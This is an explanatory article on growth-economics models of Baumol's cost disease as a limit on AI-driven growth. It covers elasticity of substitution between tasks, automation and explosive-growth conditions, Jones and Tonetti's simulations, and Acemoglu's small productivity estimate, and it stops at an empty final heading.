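# How growth economists model Baumol-style bottlenecks limiting AI-driven growth

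## Baumol's cost disease in a model of automated tasks

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending and so slow the growth of the whole economy. The economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s. His best-known example was the string quartet, which needs as many players for a piece today as it did when the composer wrote it. Growth economists now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Production consists of many steps, and AI improves some of them far more than others. The essential tasks or sectors that improve slowly become bottlenecks that limit total output. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls them "weak links".

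Economists who share this reasoning still reach very different results. Some expect AI to add very little to productivity over ten years, while others have models in which growth eventually accelerates without limit. The differences come from a few assumptions about how much of the economy AI affects, how well more of one thing makes up for less of another, how quickly firms automate the remaining tasks, and whether AI also speeds up research.

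### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a sector where productivity rises and one where it stagnates. Suppose that spending is initially split equally between the two, that labour is the only input, and that productivity grows by 4% a year in the fast sector and not at all in the slow one. Buyers also want the two outputs in fixed proportion, such as a set number of units of software for every house. Overall growth then starts at 2% a year, half the fast sector's rate.

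Growth then slows. As productivity rises, the fast sector needs fewer workers to keep its output in proportion to the slow sector's, and the workers who leave it go to the slow sector. After 50 years, a worker in the fast sector produces about seven times as much as at the start, so each unit costs about a seventh of what it did, relative to the slow sector's product. The fast sector's share of spending has fallen from 50% to about 12%, and overall growth has fallen to 12% of 4%, or about 0.5% a year. Total output is by then 75% higher than at the start. It can never more than double, because it approaches that limit as practically every worker moves to the slow sector and the fast sector's product comes to cost almost nothing.

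US data support much of this. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus examined US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that the relative prices of technologically stagnant ones clearly rose. Their real output also fell relative to that of other industries, so buyers did shift towards what had become cheaper, and fixed proportions are too strict an assumption. At the opposite extreme, buyers would always spend half their money on each product, the fast sector would keep its weight in the economy, and growth would stay at 2%. Most of the argument about AI concerns where the economy lies between these two cases.

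### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

The newer models replace sectors with tasks. A task is a step in production that labour can do, and that capital, including AI, can do once firms have automated it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that labour and capital are perfect substitutes within each task, though their productivities can differ. A firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a worker, given the wage and the rental price of capital.

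Between tasks substitution is much harder. Its ease is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which enters through the function that combines the tasks into total output Y:

Y = [ Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ is its weight. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0 and constant spending shares to σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with enormous output adds a term close to zero, while a task with tiny output adds a huge term that pulls the total down. This makes every task essential. With two tasks, weights of one and σ = 0.5, the function reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), and two units of each task give one unit of output. If task 1 then grows without limit while task 2 stays at two units, total output approaches two units but never exceeds it.

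### How much output can rise when some tasks cost nothing

Jones and Tonetti use this function to put a ceiling on what AI could do to a fixed set of tasks. Let s be the share of total cost that those tasks account for today. In a competitive economy a task's cost share equals its term in the sum, αᵢ(Yᵢ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), and the shares of all tasks add up to one. If AI makes the chosen tasks infinitely productive, their terms drop to zero and 1 − s is left. Raising that remainder to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the ratio of new output to old:

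(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If AI could do everything software now does, in unlimited amounts and at no cost, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider a more speculative case, in which AI automates all cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assign half of that to tasks that a remote worker with a computer could do. Infinite productivity in this third of the economy would raise GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3 (the formula gives closer to 19%).

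Jones uses a larger share in a summer 2026 article. Cognitive labour there accounts for 50% of inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article. The formula gives 19% at σ = 0.2, the elasticity that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports for Jones and Tonetti's model. At σ = 0.3, the same share would give 35%. The results for a third and a half are therefore nearly identical because the elasticity is lower for the half.

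All these figures hold the inputs to the other tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti derive their result "assuming no other changes", and this condition matters a great deal because people whose work a machine does for free would presumably do something else. Suppose that the freed workers and capital move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the inputs already in use. The remaining tasks used 1 − s of all inputs and now use all of them, so their output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Multiplying the two factors changes the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ), and the 18% becomes about 78%.

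| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ | Rise in GDP, other inputs fixed | Rise in GDP, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the model and is not a finding of Jones and Tonetti, although the exponent 1/(1−σ) appears in their growth accounting, where a given amount of labour concentrates on fewer tasks. The column's figures are also on the high side. In the cognitive case, the freed inputs are all workers, but the remaining tasks use labour and capital in equal parts. If the number of people in manual work doubles and the capital stock stays the same, the same function gives a rise of about 48%.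 Investment would have to supply the rest, and former office workers would have to be as good at nursing or wiring as the people who do it now. Even so, for large shares of the economy, the assumption about where workers go affects the result more than a modest change in σ does. The 18% is best read as the effect before any workers move to other tasks.

### Evidence that σ is below 1

Nobody observes σ between tasks directly. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, and Jones and Tonetti rely on three such studies. Gechert and colleagues find an average of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, Oberfield and Raval estimate values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young estimates values of 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds on σ because estimates of capital-labour substitution include the additional tasks firms can automate when wages rise, as well as substitution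 between tasks. Their baseline for σ is 0.3.

Newer estimates support the same conclusion. In *Is Software Eating the World*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) used data on nine industries in eleven European countries and the United States to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labour, and of 0.39 between software and all other inputs. They warn that these estimates measure σ between tasks only if capital and labour substitute perfectly within each task, which they consider a very strong assumption.

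Computers' share of income provides a rougher but more intuitive test. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper. In US private business, that share rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s boom, but has fallen to 3.0% since 2000. Firms were also putting computers to new uses, which by itself raises the share, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that lower prices reduced the share by more than new uses raised it, and that σ is below 1.

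Bontadini and colleagues find that software's share of US income has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. They also point out that national accounts record a firm's payments for cloud computing as a purchase of services rather than as capital income, which understates the capital share in industries that use AI and biases estimates of the elasticity downward there. The error largely cancels in economy-wide totals, which still include the cloud provider's income, so it affects the figure for computers less than it affects estimates by industry. A rising software share is still compatible with σ below 1 if firms are shifting tasks to software faster than its falling price reduces spending on it.

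Overall, the evidence makes it sensible to assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1 for the technologies people have used so far, but it is not precise enough to predict the size of the gain. If output from tasks that make up a third of GDP became unlimited while other inputs stayed fixed, GDP would rise by 11% with σ = 0.2 and by 158% with σ = 0.7.

### Automation that never stops

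A ceiling for a fixed set of tasks does not account for firms automating new ones. The standard model of that process is in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The chapter treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with the spinning jenny, and argues that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

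They had a puzzle to solve. In an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, which assumes σ = 1, the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital) equals the fraction of tasks that firms have automated, and the growth rate rises with it. Yet through most of the twentieth century the United States automated heavily while its growth rate and its capital share stayed roughly level. Aghion and his co-authors keep Zeira's division of labour, in which one unit of labour makes one unit of a good until automation and one unit of capital does so afterwards. They change the elasticity to less than 1. Writing β for the automated fraction, K for capital and L for labour, and converting their notation to σ, the ratio of capital income to labour income becomes:

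(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

Automation raises β and with it the capital share. Capital accumulation raises K/L, which makes automated goods cheaper, but buyers do not increase their purchases in proportion, so the capital share falls. These two forces can offset each other. For example, with σ = 0.5, half of all tasks automated and two units of capital for each unit of labour, capital receives one third of income. If firms automate another tenth of all tasks, raising β to 0.6, the capital share rises to 53%. It returns to one third once K/L reaches 4.5.

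In their main simulation, Aghion and colleagues start with no automation and let firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the number left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. Output still settles into steady exponential growth, and the capital share of income rises from zero and levels off at around one third. Labour keeps about two thirds of income even as people do a shrinking fraction of the tasks, because those tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap.

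Growth is steady because a fixed workforce concentrates on ever fewer tasks. If firms automate a fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, the effective amount of labour grows at the rate θ/(1−σ), with the same exponent as in the calculation with moving workers. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year yields 2% growth. In Baumol's example growth fades because the slow sector stays slow for ever, whereas here tasks continually leave it. A single burst of automation has only a level effect, raising output once without changing the long-run growth rate. A lasting increase in the pace of automation raises the growth rate. If firms automated 2% of the remaining tasks a year, growth in this example would be 4%. Growth can therefore be fast despite weak links, provided that firms automate the remaining tasks quickly and that there are none they cannot, or by law may not, automate.

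One condition for the steady path is that automation is the only form of technical progress. The chapter describes this as too extreme, because tractors and computers also improve after they have replaced people. If general productivity rises as well, balanced growth usually breaks down, and either the capital share or the growth rate drifts upwards. In a second simulation, general productivity grows by 2% a year and automation proceeds at the pace that holds the capital share constant, and the growth rate of GDP keeps rising. A third simulation alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years of none, and its results are closer to recent American experience, with a high capital share and fairly slow growth.

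A stable capital share also requires that automation not go too much faster than investment. An economy that invests 21% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and grows at 2% will settle at a capital stock of three times annual output. At σ = 0.5, this gives a capital share of one third. But its capital can never grow by more than 16% a year. If firms automated more than 8% of the remaining tasks annually, effective labour would grow faster than capital, capital would become the scarce input, and the capital share would approach 100%. The one-third share therefore depends on moderate automation, and anyone who expects AI to take over most remaining work within a few years cannot assume it.

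Historical data give some support to the idea that growth comes from extending automation to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had improved as they did but no more tasks had been automated after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023. The estimate is fragile because it relies on a language model's judgements of which tasks firms had automated in which decade. If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by those judgements, the data no longer provide evidence that machines improved appreciably faster than people, and the 87% lower bound no longer follows.

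### Slow growth and living standards

Coey (2025) accepts the mechanism of the cost disease but disputes what people infer from it. In his example, an economy makes houses and computer code, and productivity rises only in code. Workers gradually move into housing, and measured growth approaches zero because each product is weighted by its share of spending, and the price of code falls so fast that its share shrinks toward zero even as its quantity grows enormously. People in such an economy could be vastly richer than before. Coey compares it with Nordhaus's work on lighting, where most of the enormous gains never showed up in GDP. He concludes that economists should ask which sectors AI will improve and by how much, and worry less about the eventual growth rate.

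He is right about growth rates. In the model with labour alone, growth eventually falls to zero, but output rises over all time by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)). If the improving sector starts with half of spending (s = 0.5), output doubles at σ = 0, quadruples at σ = 0.5 and rises about a thousandfold at σ = 0.9. A forecast of zero growth is therefore almost no guide to how well people will eventually live.

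The objection is weaker when applied to the level of GDP. A properly constructed index of real GDP would record the doubling or the thousandfold rise along the way. Coey concedes this in a footnote, provided that preferences are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor people facing the same prices divide their spending in the same proportions. The task models make an equivalent assumption, so their estimate of 18% or 78% more output is already an estimate of how much better off people become. A larger estimate would have to include something the models leave out. Plausible candidates include new goods and quality improvements that statisticians miss, and longer healthy lives, which Jones's summer article discusses as a possible result of AI-based research.

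Coey's other argument is that σ itself can rise. Few people in 1800 could have named a substitute for a live string quartet, but recordings have since become one, and Baumol himself acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance. Large productivity gains in one sector give firms a strong incentive to find ways to use its products in place of scarce ones. Coey's later essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), applies the point to Jones and Tonetti, whose model has one general stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks. In practice, Coey argues, inventors would aim at the bottlenecks. But firms had the same incentive during half a century of collapsing computer prices, and the share of income that computers earn still fell. To escape that pattern, AI would have to be better than earlier computers at taking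 over the tasks that limit output, and success would matter most in research.

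## Whether automating research leads to explosive growth

Research differs from other work because a new idea can raise productivity throughout the economy without being used up. If AI speeds up research, the extra ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines that can do more research. Whether this loop makes growth accelerate depends on how essential the remaining human steps are and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

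### The equation for ideas

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a set of tasks, just as they treat the production of goods. Writing A for the stock of ideas, which in their simplest version equals output per worker, the flow of new ideas is:

dA/dt = A^φ × [ Σ Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Xᵢ is the amount of research task i that people or machines carry out, and the bracket measures effective research. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. At φ = 1, a constant research effort keeps ideas growing at a constant rate. Below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the same effort produces slower and slower growth. Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2, a value they take from earlier research. With this value, each time A doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research.

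Suppose AI takes over some research tasks and automation then stops. If σ is below 1 and machines keep getting more plentiful, the gain comes from concentrating people on fewer tasks, as in goods production. If the number of tasks left to people halves and σ = 0.5, effective research quadruples. The stock of ideas eventually becomes four times as large as it would have been without the automation if φ = 0, but only 59% larger if φ = −2. In both cases growth returns to its old rate, so this is a level effect. A single round of automation would raise growth permanently only if φ = 1.

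Continuing automation does raise the growth rate. If AI takes over a fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year and the number of researchers grows at rate n, ideas grow in the long run at the rate:

(θ/(1−σ) + n)/(1−φ)

With σ = 0.5, φ = 0 and 1% more researchers each year, ideas grow by 1% a year without automation and by 3% if AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. The formula holds only if machines stay plentiful relative to researchers. If the share of remaining tasks automated each year, θ, is constant, the growth rate is constant too, so growth can keep accelerating only if θ rises or all research tasks are automated.

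### How growth becomes explosive

Explosive growth can mean that the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, or that output becomes infinite at a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a singularity. Fully automating goods production is enough for the milder version. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, and no longer depends on labour. It grows at a rate of g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If g is 2%, s is 20%, δ is 5% and a unit of capital initially yields 0.4 units of output a year, growth is 5% at first, 13% after 35 years and 29% after 70, even though technology improves no faster than before.

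Full automation of research can produce a singularity. Machines replace researchers in the equation, which becomes dA/dt = K × A^φ. If capital, K, grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ, so each advance speeds up the next when φ is above zero. Output becomes infinite after 1/(φg₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate of A. At φ = 0.5, that takes 100 years if g₀ is 2% and 20 years if it is 10%.

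At φ = −2, the same equations give a far weaker result if people still make the goods. If the number of people grows by 1% a year, automating all of research raises long-run growth in output per person from about 0.33% to 0.5%. Research then depends on the supply of machines, which depends on output, which still depends on workers. If machines also make all the goods, more machines produce more output and so more machines, and the equations lead to a singularity even at φ = −2. In their review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

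Partial automation can also be enough if σ = 1. Let α be the automated share of goods tasks and β that of research tasks. When output is proportional to A, a singularity occurs if

[1/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)] > 1

With half the tasks automated in each and φ = 0.5, the left side is 2. At φ = −2, explosive growth would require automating more than three quarters of the tasks in both. Partial automation is enough here because a growing stock of machines can make up for a fixed number of people.

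Automating only some research tasks cannot produce explosive growth if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, because the tasks left to humans still limit total research output. If σ = 0.5 and machines do 99% of research tasks, each researcher accomplishes as much as 10,000 did without automation. This level effect is enormous, but the multiple stays at 10,000 until AI takes over more tasks.

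Charles Jones has marked corrections on the copy of the chapter he posts online. Most fix typesetting or notation, such as a reversed sign in the definition of ρ, but he also marks the last step of the proof for σ = 1 as wrong. Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, found the error and supplied a correct proof, and Jones links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The corrections do not change the condition for a singularity.

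### Three technical bottlenecks

The most familiar obstacle to explosive growth is an essential task that AI cannot do. Growth may still be faster than today if machines do everything else, but the singularities that require full automation cannot occur.

The search for ideas poses a second obstacle. Researchers now have to learn more than their predecessors before they can add anything. AI may avoid this problem if it can absorb far more knowledge than a person. But if people have already found the easiest ideas, AI will also face a depleted supply. In the chapter's fishing metaphor, AI may help the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth explodes only if φ is above zero. This holds when only research is automated, but the calculation at φ = −2 suggests that depletion is a much weaker barrier once machines also produce the goods.

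Physical law can be a bottleneck even when machines do everything. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face limits such as Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. A superintelligent AI might become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks and still be unable to exceed such limits in physical tasks. These limits rule out infinite output in finite time, but they do not necessarily stop growth, because an economy whose machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply can still grow by building more machines.

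The chapter also describes an economic obstacle. If each innovation displaces the last almost immediately, nobody profits from the human part of research, and people stop doing it.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how quickly automation weakens these bottlenecks. They split growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into a baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks, and an additional gain from machines improving faster than people. This gain equals the capital share times the gap between the two rates of improvement.

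Since 1950, output per worker in US private business, adjusted for labour's share of income, has grown 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At their σ of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7%/(1−0.3), or 2.4% a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Nearly all TFP growth, 1.2% a year, must then have come from machines. Since capital received 35% of income on average, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at given tasks. The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

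This explains the 87% in the previous section. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share would have been almost zero in 2023 instead of 42%. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing.

Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them. By these judgements, the automated share in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true automation rate was half of what they imply, the baseline becomes 1.1% and the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The choice of σ matters less, since freezing automation still removes at least 57% of growth at σ = 0.1.

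Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times to estimate its error. Their estimates have already changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, credits automation with "around half" of past growth.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which a constant share of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much faster than people, which leads firms to automate more tasks. One set of simulations continues the historical pattern in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer sector. The table shows the results from the paper's March 2026 version.

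| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite output around 2060 |
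| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth finally falls to about 0.5% | Growth finally falls to about 0.5% |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, because the economy is still far from automating the last tasks.

The 0.5% is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people themselves improve. Output would still be far higher by then. In the model, people do 19% of tasks in 2023. If they all worked on just 3% of tasks and everything else were practically free, output per person would rise about eighteenfold at σ = 0.3.

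The long-run results depend on the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti measure with Φ, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. Otherwise growth explodes. Φ is 2.06 in the computer-like case and 0.95 if past patterns continue. With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there.

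This result is extremely sensitive to parameter values. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would push Φ just above 1 and make growth explosive. Halving the automation rate alone in the approximate formula for Φ would reduce Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%. The simulations are therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about whether growth eventually explodes, and even over those decades, the choice between the two calibrations matters more than anything else.

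Later simulations show somewhat faster growth. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the computer-like case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady improvement of computer chips. His chart marks growth rates of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%, compared with 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% in March. Bayesian Investor dates the 13% rate to 2040. The case that continues past patterns barely changes.

Jones considers an acceleration distinctly possible but expects it to be slow. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Conversable Economist quotes his observation that many earlier inventions also automated parts of research without changing that rate. In the abstract of his essay, Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a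 single essential link can do great harm.

### Whether AI can outrun the bottlenecks

Coey doubts that a model fitted to decades of past data can capture recent changes in AI. Besides objecting that inventors would aim at the bottlenecks, he points out that a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI research speeding up further AI research. He also suspects that AI will change φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which matters a great deal in the long run because Φ is so close to 1. Finally, he notes that the model treats labour and capital as perfect substitutes within each task, so better machines never make a person better at a bottleneck task. If AI helps a nurse or an electrician work faster, output can rise without full automation of the job.

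Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a form of labour that firms can accumulate by investing in AI. In the task model, they are close to another kind of capital. Adding them changes the forecast mainly if they can do tasks that other machines cannot, and the disagreement is then about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor, for example, expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that once human labour no longer limits growth, the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks stops mattering, and inputs such as energy become the constraint.

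Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model", and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides one. In it, progress in each research sector makes research in the others more productive. This technological loop works alongside an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

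Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, reached a more cautious conclusion in 2025. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he argues that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can help produce ideas. Jones and Tonetti note that Benjamin Jones works with cost shares, as they do for GDP. Under their formula, if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for half the cost of research, research output would double at σ = 0.5, with other inputs fixed. At φ = −2, that doubling would eventually make the stock of ideas only 26% larger than it would otherwise have been.

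The two positions are compatible, because that calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed, while Davidson and colleagues let it grow. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". In Aghion and colleagues' equations, a singularity is impossible if σ is below 1 and 95% of research outside software is always done by humans. The six-year result is therefore convincing only if you expect automation to spread quickly from software to laboratories and factories.

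Past data offer little sign of that. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate in private business has been roughly 2% a year since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000, though it has risen substantially in software. These estimates depend on the same ChatGPT judgements and end before most of the recent progress in AI, so they are weak evidence about what happens next. Theory does not settle the matter either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which the economy approaches full automation even with σ below 1, because data improve machines about as fast at the next task to be automated as at those already automated. The model shows that automation can keep ahead of the cost disease, but not how quickly it would do so.

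Even within AI research, software that writes better software may not be enough to sustain accelerating progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers a given stock of computers can run, from capability, which determines which tasks they can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles both. If capability lags, people become the limiting factor. If efficiency lags, the number of automated researchers stops growing, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential progress as ideas get harder to find.

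Adding automated researchers may also speed up research less than proportionally, because some work has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this constraint. A million copies of a researcher cannot finish a project in a day if each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before. Jones and Tonetti leave this constraint out by assuming that doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas at any given moment. If the constraint applies, the explosion in their computer-like case would probably come later than 2060.

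## Acemoglu's estimate and what makes it small

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has made the lowest of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effect. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years in total. For comparison, he cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth every year. His model combines tasks with the same function as the models above and sets σ at 0.5, but bottlenecks don't explain his low estimate, because σ has almost no influence on it.

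### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how improvements in parts of an economy add up. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, a small improvement in some tasks raises TFP by:

the tasks' share of GDP × the average cost saving in those tasks

If a task accounts for 10% of GDP and becomes 5% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5%. The formula can be applied without knowing σ or where the freed workers go. Before the change, an extra hour of work is worth the same in every task, because otherwise firms would already have moved workers to the more valuable ones. Moving a few hours between tasks therefore barely changes the value of total output. This reasoning fails for large changes, which is why σ matters so much for the output limits in the first section.

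### From exposed tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu starts with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could eventually do, including with software built on top of it. He counts a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20% of the economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to hand 23% of these tasks to AI within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that figure for computer vision, and Acemoglu applies it to all exposed tasks because it was the only estimate he had. The tasks handed to AI would then account for 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP.

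Acemoglu estimates the savings by averaging the results of two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that professionals using ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in 40% less time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service agents with an AI assistant worked 14% faster. He takes the average, 27%, as the saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of total costs in the exposed tasks, so the overall saving is 27% × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

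The two time scales are easy to confuse. Tyler Cowen discussed an early draft in his Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He stressed that the draft's figure of 0.71% was a ten-year total, and added that he would have found a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible. The draft's figure appears to reflect a labour share of 0.57, a value that later papers still attribute to Acemoglu. The current figure of 0.66% appears in both the NBER working paper and the version in a 2025 issue of *Economic Policy*.

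GDP rises by more than TFP because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. Assuming that the capital stock grows in proportion to output, Acemoglu divides the TFP gain by one minus the capital share, which he puts at 43%. A TFP gain of 0.66% then becomes a GDP gain of 1.16%. If AI sets off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies, the GDP gain rises to 1.56%. He points out that the additional investment comes out of consumption, so the larger GDP figure overstates how much better off people become.

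### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments measured tasks that suit AI unusually well. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and results, such as boiling an egg or checking the identity of someone locked out of an account. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn, because the right answer depends on many details of the patient's history and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI system therefore has to copy what doctors usually do, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor.

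To divide the exposed tasks into easy and hard, he and his research assistant classified a sample of 500 by hand and trained a statistical model to sort the rest. About 73% were classified as easy. For the hard tasks he assumes labour savings of 7%, half of what the customer service study found. The calculation is then 3.3% × 14.4% for easy tasks plus 1.3% × 3.7% for hard ones, or 0.53% over ten years. The corresponding GDP gain is 0.93%, or 1.4% with an investment boom. His full range for GDP over the decade is 0.93% to 1.56%.

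Acemoglu makes clear that the 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, but it has little effect on the total. If AI saved nothing on those tasks, the gain would still be 0.48%.

### Why σ hardly affects the result

Hulten's formula is an approximation, so it could in principle hide a large effect of complementarity between tasks. The exact gain is easy to calculate. If tasks with a share s of total costs become cheaper by a fraction c, and workers and capital can move between tasks, TFP rises by a factor of:

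[1 − s + s(1−c)^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The first row of the table uses Acemoglu's inputs, s = 4.6% and c = 14.4%. The other rows keep the same tasks but increase the saving.

| Change in 4.6% of the economy | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall by 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.67% | 0.69% | 0.72% |
| AI does all the labour for free | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| The tasks cost nothing at all | 4.8% | 9.9% | No limit |

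With Acemoglu's inputs, going from fixed proportions to constant spending shares adds only 0.05 percentage points to the gain over ten years. Preventing inputs from moving also changes little, and the gain at an elasticity of σ = 0.3 would still be 0.61%. The elasticity matters much only when the affected tasks become nearly free.

Acemoglu's estimate is therefore small because AI affects less than a twentieth of the economy and saves about a seventh of the cost there. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, by contrast, AI vastly improves some tasks, and the others hold back output. A higher σ would barely change Acemoglu's result, so anyone disputing it has to dispute the share of the economy affected or the size of the savings. Acemoglu says that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the number much.

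Bottlenecks can still affect Acemoglu's estimate through the numbers he puts into his formula. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing estimates of this kind, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. An experiment that times only the drafting would overstate the saving on the whole case. So complementarity within a job could make Acemoglu's 27% saving too high, even though complementarity between tasks barely matters in his formula.

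### How well the inputs have aged

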